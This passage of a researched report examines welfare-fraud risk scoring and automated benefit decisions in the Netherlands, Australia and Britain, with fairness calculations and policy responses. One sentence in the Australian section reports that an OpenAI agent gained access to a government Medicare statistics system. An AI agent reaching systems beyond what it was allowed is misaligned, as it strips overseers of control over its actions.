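| Flagged correctly | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Worth investigating but missed | 261 | 243 |

There are at least four ways to compare the two columns:

- The model flagged 35% of citizens and 53% of non-citizens.
- Of the people it flagged, it was wrong about 40% of the citizens and 33% of the non-citizens.
- It wrongly flagged 14% of all citizens and 18% of all non-citizens.
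- Among applicants who had done nothing to deserve an investigation, it flagged 26% of the citizens and 44% of the non-citizens.

By the second measure, the model was harder on Dutch citizens, and by the other three it was harder on non-citizens. The measures disagree because officials had judged a larger share of non-citizens to be worth investigating. They are connected by the formula

share of honest people flagged = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (w ÷ (1 − w)) × c,

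where p is the share of the group worth investigating, w is the share of flags that are wrong and c is the share of deserving cases the model catches. The first factor is 0.89 for citizens and 1.48 for non-citizens. Even if w and c were identical for the two groups, an honest non-citizen would therefore be 1.67 times as likely to be flagged.

Amsterdam chose the third measure, the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that unjustified investigations cause harm and that every group should bear an equal part of that harm. It rejected the second measure because it thought that measure was mostly about the model's efficiency.

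The choice is defensible, but it protects honest non-citizens less than it seems to. Only 403 of every thousand non-citizens were honest. Even if the city had cut wrong flags among non-citizens from 177 to 137 per thousand, the citizens' rate, it would still have flagged 34% of honest non-citizens, against 26% of honest citizens. The fourth measure, the share of honest people wrongly flagged, is the one that matters to somebody who has filled in the form correctly.

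All of these figures also depend on the officials' labels. If officials had found fault more readily with foreigners' applications, their prejudice would explain part of the difference between 470 and 597, and no calculation based on the same labels could reveal it.

### The repair and the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly selected than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one.

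The caseworkers' old method was also biased, but differently. It wrongly picked women more often than men, and it seems to have picked non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones, so the model was worse on nationality than the caseworkers it was going to replace.

The city then tried to repair the model by reweighting its training data. For example, if officials had found 60 of 100 past non-Western cases worth investigating, and 45 of 100 Western ones, the designers would give each group a weighted total of 52.5 such cases. Each of the 60 non-Western cases would count as 0.875 of a case, and each of the 45 Western ones as 1.17. The remaining non-Western cases would count for more, and the remaining Western ones for less. The labels would stay the same, but nationality and being worth investigating would be unrelated in the weighted data.

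The city had tried to correct only for nationality, and in tests this worked. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags. But the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and the correction widened that gap.

From June to August 2023 the city let the repaired model screen all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had mostly reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The number of investigations went up instead of down, and their chance of finding something hardly changed. In late November the city announced that it would shelve the project.

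### What the repair could not fix

A higher cut-off would have fixed part of the problem by reducing the number of investigations. The model had learned from data in which most cases were suspicious, so its cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. At the original model's error rate, it would have flagged 26% of honest Dutch applicants, several times the total share of people caseworkers used to pick.

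The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the training data. Three months may also have been too short to measure differences between groups reliably, in which case part of the new bias was due to chance. Either explanation casts doubt on technical fixes, because a correction tuned to past data may not hold for new applicants, and a city can find out only by using the model on people who need the money to live on.

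Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the trade-offs by comparing them to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The formula shows that an imperfect model cannot be equally fair by every measure when the groups differ. But a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, and a model that made no mistakes would satisfy the second, third and fourth measures at once. Amsterdam's model was no better than the city's caseworkers at finding doubtful applications, so its low accuracy left little room to narrow the gaps this way.

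People close to the project disagreed about what to learn from it. In an article hosted by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, one of its defenders, de Koning, saw Smart Check as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. A critic, de Zwart, thought that no technical tweaking could remove the risk to claimants' rights. The pilot does not settle this, because one model's failure does not prove that all models will fail. But Amsterdam had money, goodwill and openness, and few welfare offices will make a more serious attempt.

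Unlike Rotterdam and DUO, the city set measurable goals in advance and stopped when the model missed them. Its Algorithm Register entry for *Researchworthiness* lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide. None of these prevented the bias in the pilot, which the city discovered only by counting mistakes in each group.

Stopping also had a downside if caseworkers took the screening back, because their process had wrongly picked women more often than men. The city knew about that bias only because it had measured the old method to compare it with the model.

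### After SyRI

The SyRI judgment ended one law, but not the work that the law had covered.

In December 2022 journalists reported that the social affairs ministry had continued data-driven checks in selected neighbourhoods after the judgment, using an adapted version of the SyRI method. Such a scaled-back project may be lawful under the judgment, but residents again learned of the checks from the press.

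A new law, the *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (WGS, or Data Processing by Partnerships Act), offers a broader basis for the same kind of work. It took effect in 2025 and allows bodies such as the tax authority, the police and municipalities to link and analyse personal data on a large scale, for example to estimate the risk of fraud or crime. Opponents called it "Super SyRI".

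The nickname is only partly fair. The law names the partnerships that may use it, and they deal mainly with organised crime, money laundering and people with complex problems, so most benefit claimants will probably never come into contact with it. But like SyRI, the law lacks an independent check. The data protection authority wanted a judge to review the data exchange and profiling. According to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, the government instead gave agencies extra duties to check for themselves that their profiling is lawful. Agencies can also often refuse to show people the data they hold on them. The judges in the SyRI case had counted both the lack of an independent check and the withholding of data against the state.

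The WGS is a re-emergence by the definition used here, because part of SyRI's function returned under another rule. The re-emergence was not hidden, since parliament debated the law for years and the data protection authority objected in public. However, outsiders cannot easily see how the partnerships use the law.

### Rules that nobody calls an algorithm

Simple selection rules are harder to trace. The benefits service's "high benefit, high risk" rule, for example, was a single threshold. An official can apply such a rule with a spreadsheet, without a model, supplier or data scientist, so there may be no project that anyone would think to register.

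Agencies classify their own algorithms. In a 2025 study, the foundation Algorithm Audit found that central government had classed only 13 of 370 algorithms as high-risk, and it disputed that classification. In early 2026 the data protection authority warned that agencies were misclassifying algorithms to avoid transparency rules. Confusion could also explain much of this pattern, since the European definition is new and agencies are unsure how to interpret it.

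The tax authority shared another system, the Risk Analysis Model, with the benefits service and customs. In 2023 it emerged that the authority had collected personal data on a large scale without a legal basis until 2021. This system had escaped notice despite years of news coverage of the scandal over the childcare model. The consultancy KPMG later found that the Risk Analysis Model had processed second nationalities and that staff regularly searched it by postcode and surname.

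Surnames became an issue again in October 2026, when the newspaper AD and the programme EenVandaag reported that the fraud unit of the employee insurance agency, UWV, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily. The reports were based on an internal analysis that the agency's board had held since December, according to *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The social affairs minister, Hans Vijlbrief, wanted a thorough investigation.

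The UWV analysis does not prove that a model was involved. Unequal fines can result from how the agency selects people, from how staff judge whether a mistake was deliberate, or from real differences in how often people break the rules. But heavier fines suggest that at least some of the difference arose after selection. Even a complete register of algorithms would not have revealed that.

| System or practice | How it came to light | When |
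|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Lawsuit | Four years after the law allowed it |
| Rotterdam's model | City audit office, then the press | Four years into its use |
| DUO's points system | Press | Eleven years into its use |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | The city, on request | During development |
| Neighbourhood checks after SyRI | Press | Almost three years after the judgment |
| WGS partnerships | Debate in parliament | Before the law took effect |
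| Tax authority's Risk Analysis Model | Official inquiries | Two years after the unlawful collection ended |
| UWV fines | Press, from an internal analysis | Ten months after the board received it |

None of the systems in the table came to light through a register entry. The table is not a fair sample, because it can include only systems that someone has discovered. Even so, it only modestly supports the claim that profiling has moved out of public view since the scandals. The neighbourhood checks fit that claim best. DUO's system, the Risk Analysis Model and the "high benefit, high risk" rule had never been in public view.

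### The call for a halt

The government set up the state commission in 2022 in response to the childcare benefits affair. It asked the commission, among other things, whether the state should ban the use of ethnicity in fighting fraud. The commission found that the law already allowed very little use of ethnicity for this purpose, and turned to the broader question of whether data-driven profiling suits a government that wants to prevent discrimination.

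In its answer, published on 7 May 2026, the commission said that public bodies should stop current and planned profiling and limit its further spread. This includes profiling in areas other than benefit fraud, such as police work. The commission did not object to collecting data to measure inequality, provided that people consent and have a say in how the data is used.

Agencies defend profiling as more efficient than random checks, but the commission says they often have no evidence for this. It recommends checking people at random or checking everyone. In theory, profiling could reduce compliance, because people who do not fit the profile can expect not to be checked.

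In the invented population of 10,000 claimants, 200 of them fraudulent, the model flagged 1,140 people, of whom 160 were fraudulent. A random check of 1,140 people would find about 23. An agency with such a good model would therefore catch far fewer fraudulent claimants if it switched to random checks. But if the model were only 50% better than chance, as Rotterdam estimated its own to be, it would find about 34, and the agency would be profiling 10,000 people to catch 11 more. The commission's case is therefore strongest against weak models, but agencies seldom publish the figures needed to judge how weak theirs are.

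The commission is also concerned that several agencies may select the same people. Suppose four agencies each wrongly flag 10% of honest people. If their reasons are unrelated, about a third of honest people will get at least one needless check. If all four rely on the same facts, such as a low income and a certain postcode, the same 10% will get four checks each and the rest will get none. Each agency's assessment would look the same in both situations. The commission therefore wants one central supervisor to review profiling in advance and consider its combined effect.

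The alternatives to profiling also have limits. Random selection spreads the burden of checks evenly, but the UWV analysis suggests that officials can still treat people unequally once they are selected. Checking everybody by hand is affordable only for small schemes. Checking everybody by computer means linking the records of all claimants, which many people objected to in Gladsaxe.

The commission argues mainly from principle and from known scandals, so it cannot say what share of Dutch profiling discriminates. It does have recent evidence that agencies supervise themselves badly. The probation service used the OxRec tool about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate reported that the tool had software errors, relied on outdated data and used proxies for migration background. The service had received warnings in 2020 but had taken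 no concrete measures. It stopped using the tool immediately after the inspection.

The commission would require the government to show that a profile is necessary, proportionate and free of discriminatory effects before it continues profiling. These conditions would add to a draft technical standard for profiling algorithms, which a working group of officials, researchers and campaigners published for consultation in March 2026. Under the draft, a profile must undergo a trial in practice and an independent audit before an agency decides to use it. The group could not agree whether indirect discrimination by race can ever be justified. Amnesty International and two other organisations held that in practice it cannot.

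### The government's answer

The commission repeated its call in its final report on 8 June 2026. Nieuws.nl's *Heerma roept overheden op tot discriminatietoets* (2026) reports that the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, first responded by asking public bodies to sign up for a voluntary "discrimination test" that helps them find risks in their own work. On 16 June the lower house rejected a motion to make the test compulsory, according to Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (2026).

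A Socialist Party MP asked the government to carry out the commission's recommendations on profiling (Beckerman, 2026, *Motie van het lid Beckerman*). Amnesty called for a legal ban and wanted agencies to stop profiling in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

The minister neither accepted nor rejected the halt. On 2 July 2026, he wrote that the cabinet would respond to the profiling report together with the final report, and that he could not yet say when or in what form (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). Eight days later he gave the upper house the same message (Heerma (2026), in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*).

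His July letter included some smaller steps. A project team will help organisations with the discrimination test for the next four years. The ministry is also looking into giving all public bodies access to a tool for detecting skewed selection, which the government's economic forecasters developed. These steps would help agencies that want to profile more carefully, but would not make any agency stop.

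The most useful step may be a planned change to the equal treatment act. The act does not currently cover decisions the state imposes on people, such as selecting them for a check, except in cases of racial discrimination in social security. So a claimant flagged partly because she is a woman, as could happen in Rotterdam, cannot ask the national human rights institute for a ruling and has to go to court. The minister expects a draft to be ready for consultation in the first half of 2027.

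On 29 September, a committee of the upper house discussed both reports with the commission's former members, as the commission no longer existed (Eerste Kamer, *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme*, 2026). In mid-October, five months after the call for a halt, the minister was still writing to parliament about the planning of the cabinet's response (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026*, 2026).

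## Did Australia and Britain build lasting safeguards after their own failures?

Robodebt, Australia's best-known welfare scandal, was a scheme to recover supposed overpayments that did not use a risk score. Centrelink, the government's benefits office, ran it from 2016 to 2019. The inquiry that followed recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Britain has had no comparable inquiry. Its government relies mainly on a standard form in which public bodies describe their algorithms, while its welfare department keeps developing models to detect fraud.

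### How Robodebt invented debts

According to *Automated decision-making*, a summary by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, a computer compared the wages in a claimant's tax office records with the wages the claimant had reported to Centrelink. If the two didn't match, Centrelink sent the person a letter. The computer followed rules that people had written in advance, as Information Age's *Centrelink trials AI to detect fraud, prioritise debts* points out, and did not estimate how likely anybody was to cheat.

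Centrelink paid benefits by the fortnight, based on what the person had earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's figure often covered a whole year. If a claimant did not supply more detail, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned this average in every fortnight.

In an invented example, a benefit pays A$540 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. He then loses his job, claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings.

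| Per fortnight, second half of the year | What happened | What the average implied |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$540 | A$90 |
| Benefit paid | A$540 | A$540 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, although he received exactly what he was entitled to. In general, for earnings high enough to reduce the benefit but not to end it, the false debt in this example is

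fortnights on benefit × 0.5 × (annual earnings ÷ 26 − 100).

The averaging calculation would have been right for somebody who earned A$1,000 every fortnight without declaring it. But people with steady wages seldom need unemployment benefit, and averages are most misleading for those who move in and out of work. An audit for bias, like the one of the Dutch student finance agency, might have found little wrong, because the calculation was wrong for claimants of any origin whose earnings varied.

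### Claimants had to disprove the debt

Before Robodebt, a mismatch prompted staff to ask questions, and they could contact the employer. The new scheme made claimants find the payslips themselves, sometimes from several years earlier. Some had worked for firms that no longer existed, and others never saw Centrelink's letter. Centrelink could then charge them the debt implied by their averaged income, often with a 10% fee on top. Dutch parents also had to prove their innocence, but officials there could usually point to a missing document or payment, while in Australia the average was often the only evidence.

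Before Robodebt, Centrelink investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. At the scheme's height, it sent about that many letters a week. Robodebt raised more than half a million inaccurate debts, according to Information Age.

Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging income did not fit the law. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, set aside several debts because an average was not evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the rulings helped only the people who had brought the cases.

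### The legal defeat and the refunds

When the first woman to challenge the scheme in the Federal Court brought her case, the government cancelled her debt before a judge could rule. Victoria Legal Aid then brought a case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay off a debt raised by the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaging her income could not prove she owed anything, and the court declared the debt invalid. iTnews ran the headline "Federal Court bins Robodebt's defective algorithm".

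In May 2020 the Australian government promised refunds. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in June 2021 found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government refunded this money, cancelled the other debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, an average of less than A$300 for each person who had repaid money.

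Centrelink knew whom it had charged and how much they had paid, so it could return the money without asking them for evidence. Compensating people for the distress was harder. Two mothers told the later inquiry about sons who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. Lawyers reopened the case because of what the inquiry had revealed about what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

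### What the Royal Commission asked for

The inquiry was a Royal Commission, which can compel witnesses to appear and agencies to hand over documents. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it and reported in July 2023. The commission made two recommendations on automation. The first was a consistent legal framework, with a clear way for people to seek review, plain explanations on departments' websites, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. The second was a new or expanded body with the power to "monitor and audit automated decision-making processes", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

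Both recommendations, however, were only to consider these changes, so the government could accept them without promising a law or an auditor. That November it accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, and said it would consider both ideas, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

A year later, the Attorney-General's Department began a public consultation. It spoke to 46 organisations and experts and received more than 40 submissions. In August 2025 it said it would use the feedback "to inform the implementation" of the recommendation (Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024)). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead the development of a framework. The Royal Commission had asked for one three years earlier.

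| What the Royal Commission wanted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A consistent legal framework | The Attorney-General is working on it, but the government has not passed a law |
| A clear route to review | Depends on the law behind each programme |
| Plain explanations on websites | A general duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies starts on 10 December |
| Algorithms open to independent experts | No general duty |
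| A body to monitor and audit | No specialist body |

The duty to disclose is the main rule parliament has enacted for automated decisions in general, and it came from a separate review of privacy law. Organisations will have to state what kinds of personal information their computer programs use, and for what kinds of decisions, if those decisions could significantly affect people (Gliddon and Pollock (2026), in *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*). This should help outsiders find the systems, but it does not give claimants individual notice or a new right to appeal.

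Agencies have a poor record of disclosing such systems when they have no specific duty to do so. The information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they were doing this, according to *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, and none had published a policy on how they used automation.

The Australian government also plans to create an AI regulator, but the plans concern companies that build frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. It announced the regulator after an OpenAI agent gained access to a government system for Medicare statistics (White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). Such a regulator would have had no reason to examine Robodebt, which divided annual income by 26 to estimate what people earned each fortnight.

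Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that comes much closer to the recommendations. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require risk assessments, explanations to the people affected, and a way for humans to override high-risk systems. It would also create a public register and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, audit the systems. That month, The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the government had still not committed to safeguards. Private members' bills seldom become law without government support.

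### Disability budgets as a test

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for the support of people with permanent and significant disabilities. Under a new planning system, an assessor reviews a person's needs and a computer then helps generate the budget. Critics call this "robo-planning" (Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*). The system resembles the home-care formulas that American courts rejected in Idaho and Arkansas. No one is under suspicion, but a mistake can leave a person without help to get out of bed.

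In August 2026 parliament passed a bill that, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), allows automated decisions in the scheme and includes protections. The main dispute was over which decisions to automate. Before it passed, iTnews reported that the bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and making a judgment. Deciding how much help somebody needs to live alone requires judgment, unlike checking that an invoice is below a price limit.

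The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing described a much more modest role for computers. Its *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) gave processing claims and payments as examples of the tasks they would do. Both accounts can be accurate, because a law can permit more than an agency currently plans to do. The permission matters more in the long run, since a later government can use all of it.

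The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, accepted that automation could benefit the scheme and that humans do not always make better decisions. But it objected that the bill allowed more than simple, rule-bound decisions to be automated, while reducing the protections that apply when a human decides (UTS (2026)). One of its directors, the former human rights commissioner Ed Santow, warned that automated decisions would be harder to review. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), a reviewer can order a new assessment, but the computer then makes the decision again.

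One concession was an amendment that requires the agency's head to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Critics of Missouri's home-care algorithm showed how effective advance publication can be by testing the algorithm before the state used it, but nobody could organise such a test in a week. It is also unclear whether anyone has properly tested the Australian tool. In *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, written for a critical news site, Weisenberger (2026) reported in September that the tool had not yet been validated and that the regulator of medical products had not approved it.

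If the Royal Commission's framework had existed, the drafters would have had to make the bill comply with it or explain why disabled people should have weaker protection than others. Instead, parliament negotiated safeguards for this scheme alone. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which guides government drafters, calls for safeguards in laws on automated decisions. It also explains how a law can treat a computer's decision as if a named person, such as the minister, had made it. The minister is then legally responsible for the decision without having seen the file.

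### The tool that assessors could not overrule

Since November 2025, assessors for home care for older people in Australia have had to enter what they learn about a person into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which determines the level of funding. Assessors cannot change the result even if they think it is clinically wrong. According to iTnews, many people who asked to be reassessed because their health had worsened were placed in a lower category.

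A Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review. Aged Care Guide lists the outcomes of 541 reviews. People withdrew 215 of these, and another 102 had no legal standing. Officials decided the remaining 224 on their merits and changed the result in 132, or 59%. This shows that the override would often have been useful, but not that 59% of all results are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review. The government had removed the override without consulting care providers or consumer groups, and had not trialled the algorithm before using it.

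In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government promised to put humans "back at the centre of human services". Two years later it did the opposite by introducing an aged-care system that removed assessors' judgment. The Senate has passed a bill to restore that judgment, but the lower house had not passed it by July 2026. In October the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026)).

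The press, the Senate and the Ombudsman took up the problem only after the tool was in use. In August 2025 iTnews reported another failure, in which a government computer system had unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments.

Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, has started to use the kind of risk scoring that Robodebt lacked. Its *How we use Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model trained on claims "previously proven to be fraudulent". The model flags claims for disaster payments, and staff check them before the agency pays. This is more careful than Robodebt because a flag leads to a check rather than a debt. The risk is that a flood victim whose claim looks unusual has to wait for money that others receive at once.

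### British councils drop their risk scores

British councils used risk scores to decide how closely to check housing benefit claims. Under "risk-based verification", software rated each new claim as low, medium or high risk, and the council asked low-risk claimants for less paperwork and high-risk claimants for more. Claimants generally did not know they had been rated. Redden and colleagues record that several councils stopped using automated versions of this process between 2013 and 2020. North Tyneside, for example, dropped its system after it marked low-risk claims as high-risk and delayed people's payments.

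The London borough of Hackney also abandoned a system for finding families who might need early help, much like the one Gladsaxe had planned. Each council decided separately, often because the software was not useful enough. That was a sensible reason to stop, but these decisions set no rule for other councils that wanted to buy something similar.

### A standard that departments could ignore

In November 2021 the British government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Public bodies fill in a form, which the government publishes online. The form starts with a short description of the system and then covers its owner, supplier and purpose, the data it uses and the role of humans. The standard was voluntary until February 2024, when the government made it compulsory for central departments. The requirement was a policy, not a law, and there is no fine for a missing record.

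Departments were slow to comply. In January 2025, almost a year after the standard became compulsory, parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records. The Dutch register, which also has no general law behind it, had about twenty times as many entries that month. The Dutch figure includes cities and other bodies, so the two are not directly comparable, but 33 is very few for a government the size of Britain's.

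The campaign group Big Brother Watch accused the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, of refusing to publish what the rules required (*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*). The department has since published records for its main fraud model and for a tool that finds messages from claimants who may be at risk of harm. The second record, DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, describes the tool clearly but gives "N/A" as the contact email, so claimants would not know where to send questions.

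### The fraud model and its own bias test

People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance to cover the weeks before their first payment. A model used by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores these requests, and staff review those above a threshold before the department pays. The model has been in use since 2021, according to Trendall (2026) in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, and scores almost a million requests a year.

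The department tested the model for fairness, and the results, which Big Brother Watch obtained, showed statistically significant differences by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. This means that chance is unlikely to explain the differences, but with so many requests, even a small gap can be statistically significant. To judge how serious the differences are, we would need to know their size and how often the model flagged honest people in each group, as Amsterdam calculated for its own model.

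Big Brother Watch calls the differences bias, and says the department uses some of these characteristics as proxies for others, such as nationality for ethnicity. If so, the test could miss differences between ethnic groups whose members are mostly British nationals. The campaign group Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* quotes the head of Universal Credit as saying that "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters". A fraud model has to treat people differently, but it matters whether the facts it uses are signs of fraud or merely signs of being foreign or ill.

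DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025) argued that the department could not do nothing about fraud, and that asking everyone for full evidence before paying an advance would be inefficient and burden honest claimants. Both points are true, but there are options in between, such as checking some requests at random. Random checks would also produce the figures needed to find out whether the model is better than chance.

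The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, looked only at concerns that the model discriminated by nationality. It asked the department for assurances and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action, according to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

### What "directly" means

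In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals proved right, and how the figures differed between protected groups. The minister gave none of these figures, replying on 22 October that the Department for Work and Pensions does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to help choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

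The two statements are compatible because a review is not a fraud investigation. In a Targeted Case Review, the department checks whether a claim is correct, usually by asking for documents. PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025) explains that reviewers look for underpayments as well as overpayments and that the process is not designed to detect deceit. But reviewers who suspect fraud can refer the person to the counter-fraud team. A model can therefore lead to a fraud investigation without referring the claim "directly".

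In an invented example, a model selects 1,000 of 10,000 claims from one group of people and 500 of 10,000 from another. Staff review all the selected claims and refer 4% of those from each group to the fraud team, or 40 people from the first group and 20 from the second. Although staff made every referral, people in the first group were twice as likely to face an investigation because the model had selected twice as many of them. The extra scrutiny may have been justified, or the model may have been unfair. Figures of the kind Spencer asked for would help show which.

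Reviews also affect far more people than fraud investigations do. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first study based on interviews with claimants who had been reviewed, reports that the programme has grown rapidly since 2022 and will eventually reach millions. The department expects to find something wrong in about 30% of reviewed cases, according to CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*. That would be a high hit rate for a risk score, but about 70% of the people reviewed would still have to send in documents for a correct claim.

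According to the charity's article, the department was already using automated data matching to choose cases for these reviews. A trained model might choose them better and spare honest claimants a review. The department would need to publish its results, including those for each group, to show this.

### The bank checks

Another British power works more like a fixed rule than a risk score. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the DWP require banks to report accounts that receive certain benefits but seem to break the rules, for example because the holder's savings exceed the limit. Banks do not hand over full statements (IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026)), but they must search the accounts of many people whom nobody suspects, which is what privacy campaigners dislike most.

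On 9 November 2026 the Press Association reported that the chancellor, John Healey, had scrapped the plan to let the DWP look into benefit claimants' bank accounts (Lynch, 2026, *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped*). But that same day a minister told MPs that the department was in a "test-and-learn phase" before it extended the measure further. Her answer, published by UK Parliament, listed three benefits that the measure covers, including Universal Credit. Two days later IBTimes UK still described the checks as current policy.

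The press may have reported a decision that the department had not yet put into effect, or the chancellor may have cancelled only the expansion. Either way, the power remains in law, and a later chancellor could use it without a new act of parliament. The Act provides for an independent person to review how the department uses this power, but no such reviewer exists for the department's fraud models.

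### The four tests

| Test | Australia | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | A legal duty to disclose from 10 December 2026, and seven days' notice of some disability-scheme systems | The transparency standard is policy, not law |
| Staffed | The Ombudsman and the information commissioner, but no specialist auditor | The data protection regulator and MPs, but no specialist auditor |
| Covers new systems | Yes, for significant decisions that use personal information | Mainly central departments, so councils can stay out |
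| Enforced | Courts can strike down unlawful debts, while the Ombudsman can only recommend changes | No penalty for a missing record |

Australia has slightly stronger safeguards on paper, mostly because of a duty that has not yet started. Neither country has a body that must approve welfare algorithms before agencies use them, or one that must regularly audit those in use. General privacy, equality and administrative law applies in both countries, but claimants usually have to know about a system before they can use these laws to challenge it.

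### Did the judge-led inquiry achieve more?

The Royal Commission uncovered facts that would not have come out in any form a department fills in about its own system. It could demand internal emails and legal advice, and it questioned former ministers in public. A later official investigation found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct. The Commission's evidence also led to the second settlement, of A$475 million for the victims.

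The backlash against Robodebt did much less to prevent the next failure. The recommendations on automation were cautious, and the government that received them had not created Robodebt, so accepting them carried little political risk. That government also had its own reasons to want faster and cheaper decisions on disability and aged care.

The British standard has the opposite strength, since it should produce information about systems while they are running, before a scandal. A determined government could make it work within months, but campaigners have revealed more about the DWP's fraud model through information requests and lawsuits than the standard did in its first years. Britain's approach has also achieved less because no single large failure has forced officials to explain themselves.

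By early 2017, within months of Robodebt's launch, claimants and journalists had worked out its flaw. Anyone who has worked irregular hours can see what is wrong with dividing a year's earnings by 26, so a published record might have exposed the problem at once. The Ombudsman investigated that year, but the Royal Commission later found that the departments had misled the investigators about the legal advice. Centrelink kept using averages for almost three more years, until it faced a court case it could not win.

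## Do European Union rules protect benefit claimants when national attention fades?

Benefit claimants in European Union countries have some protection that does not depend on public inquiries or press coverage. The GDPR has applied since 2018 to any computer system that processes personal data, however simple. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds stricter rules for AI systems that could do serious harm. National regulators and courts have to enforce both laws, and two recent cases have tested whether they do. Sweden's social insurance agency withdrew a fraud model after journalists exposed it in 2024, and campaigners in France are suing over a scoring system that the family benefits agency still uses.

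### When a score counts as a decision

Agencies that score benefit claimants usually argue that the GDPR's limit on solely automated decisions does not apply to them because an official makes the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice weakened this argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. The company gave her only a general explanation and argued that the lender had made the decision.

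The judges held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. They reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the lender does not know how it was calculated and the company that does know could claim it had made no decision.

The court set three conditions, which French campaigners quote in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief for their own case. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. For a welfare agency, this shifts attention from whether an official signs the decision to how much the official relies on the score.

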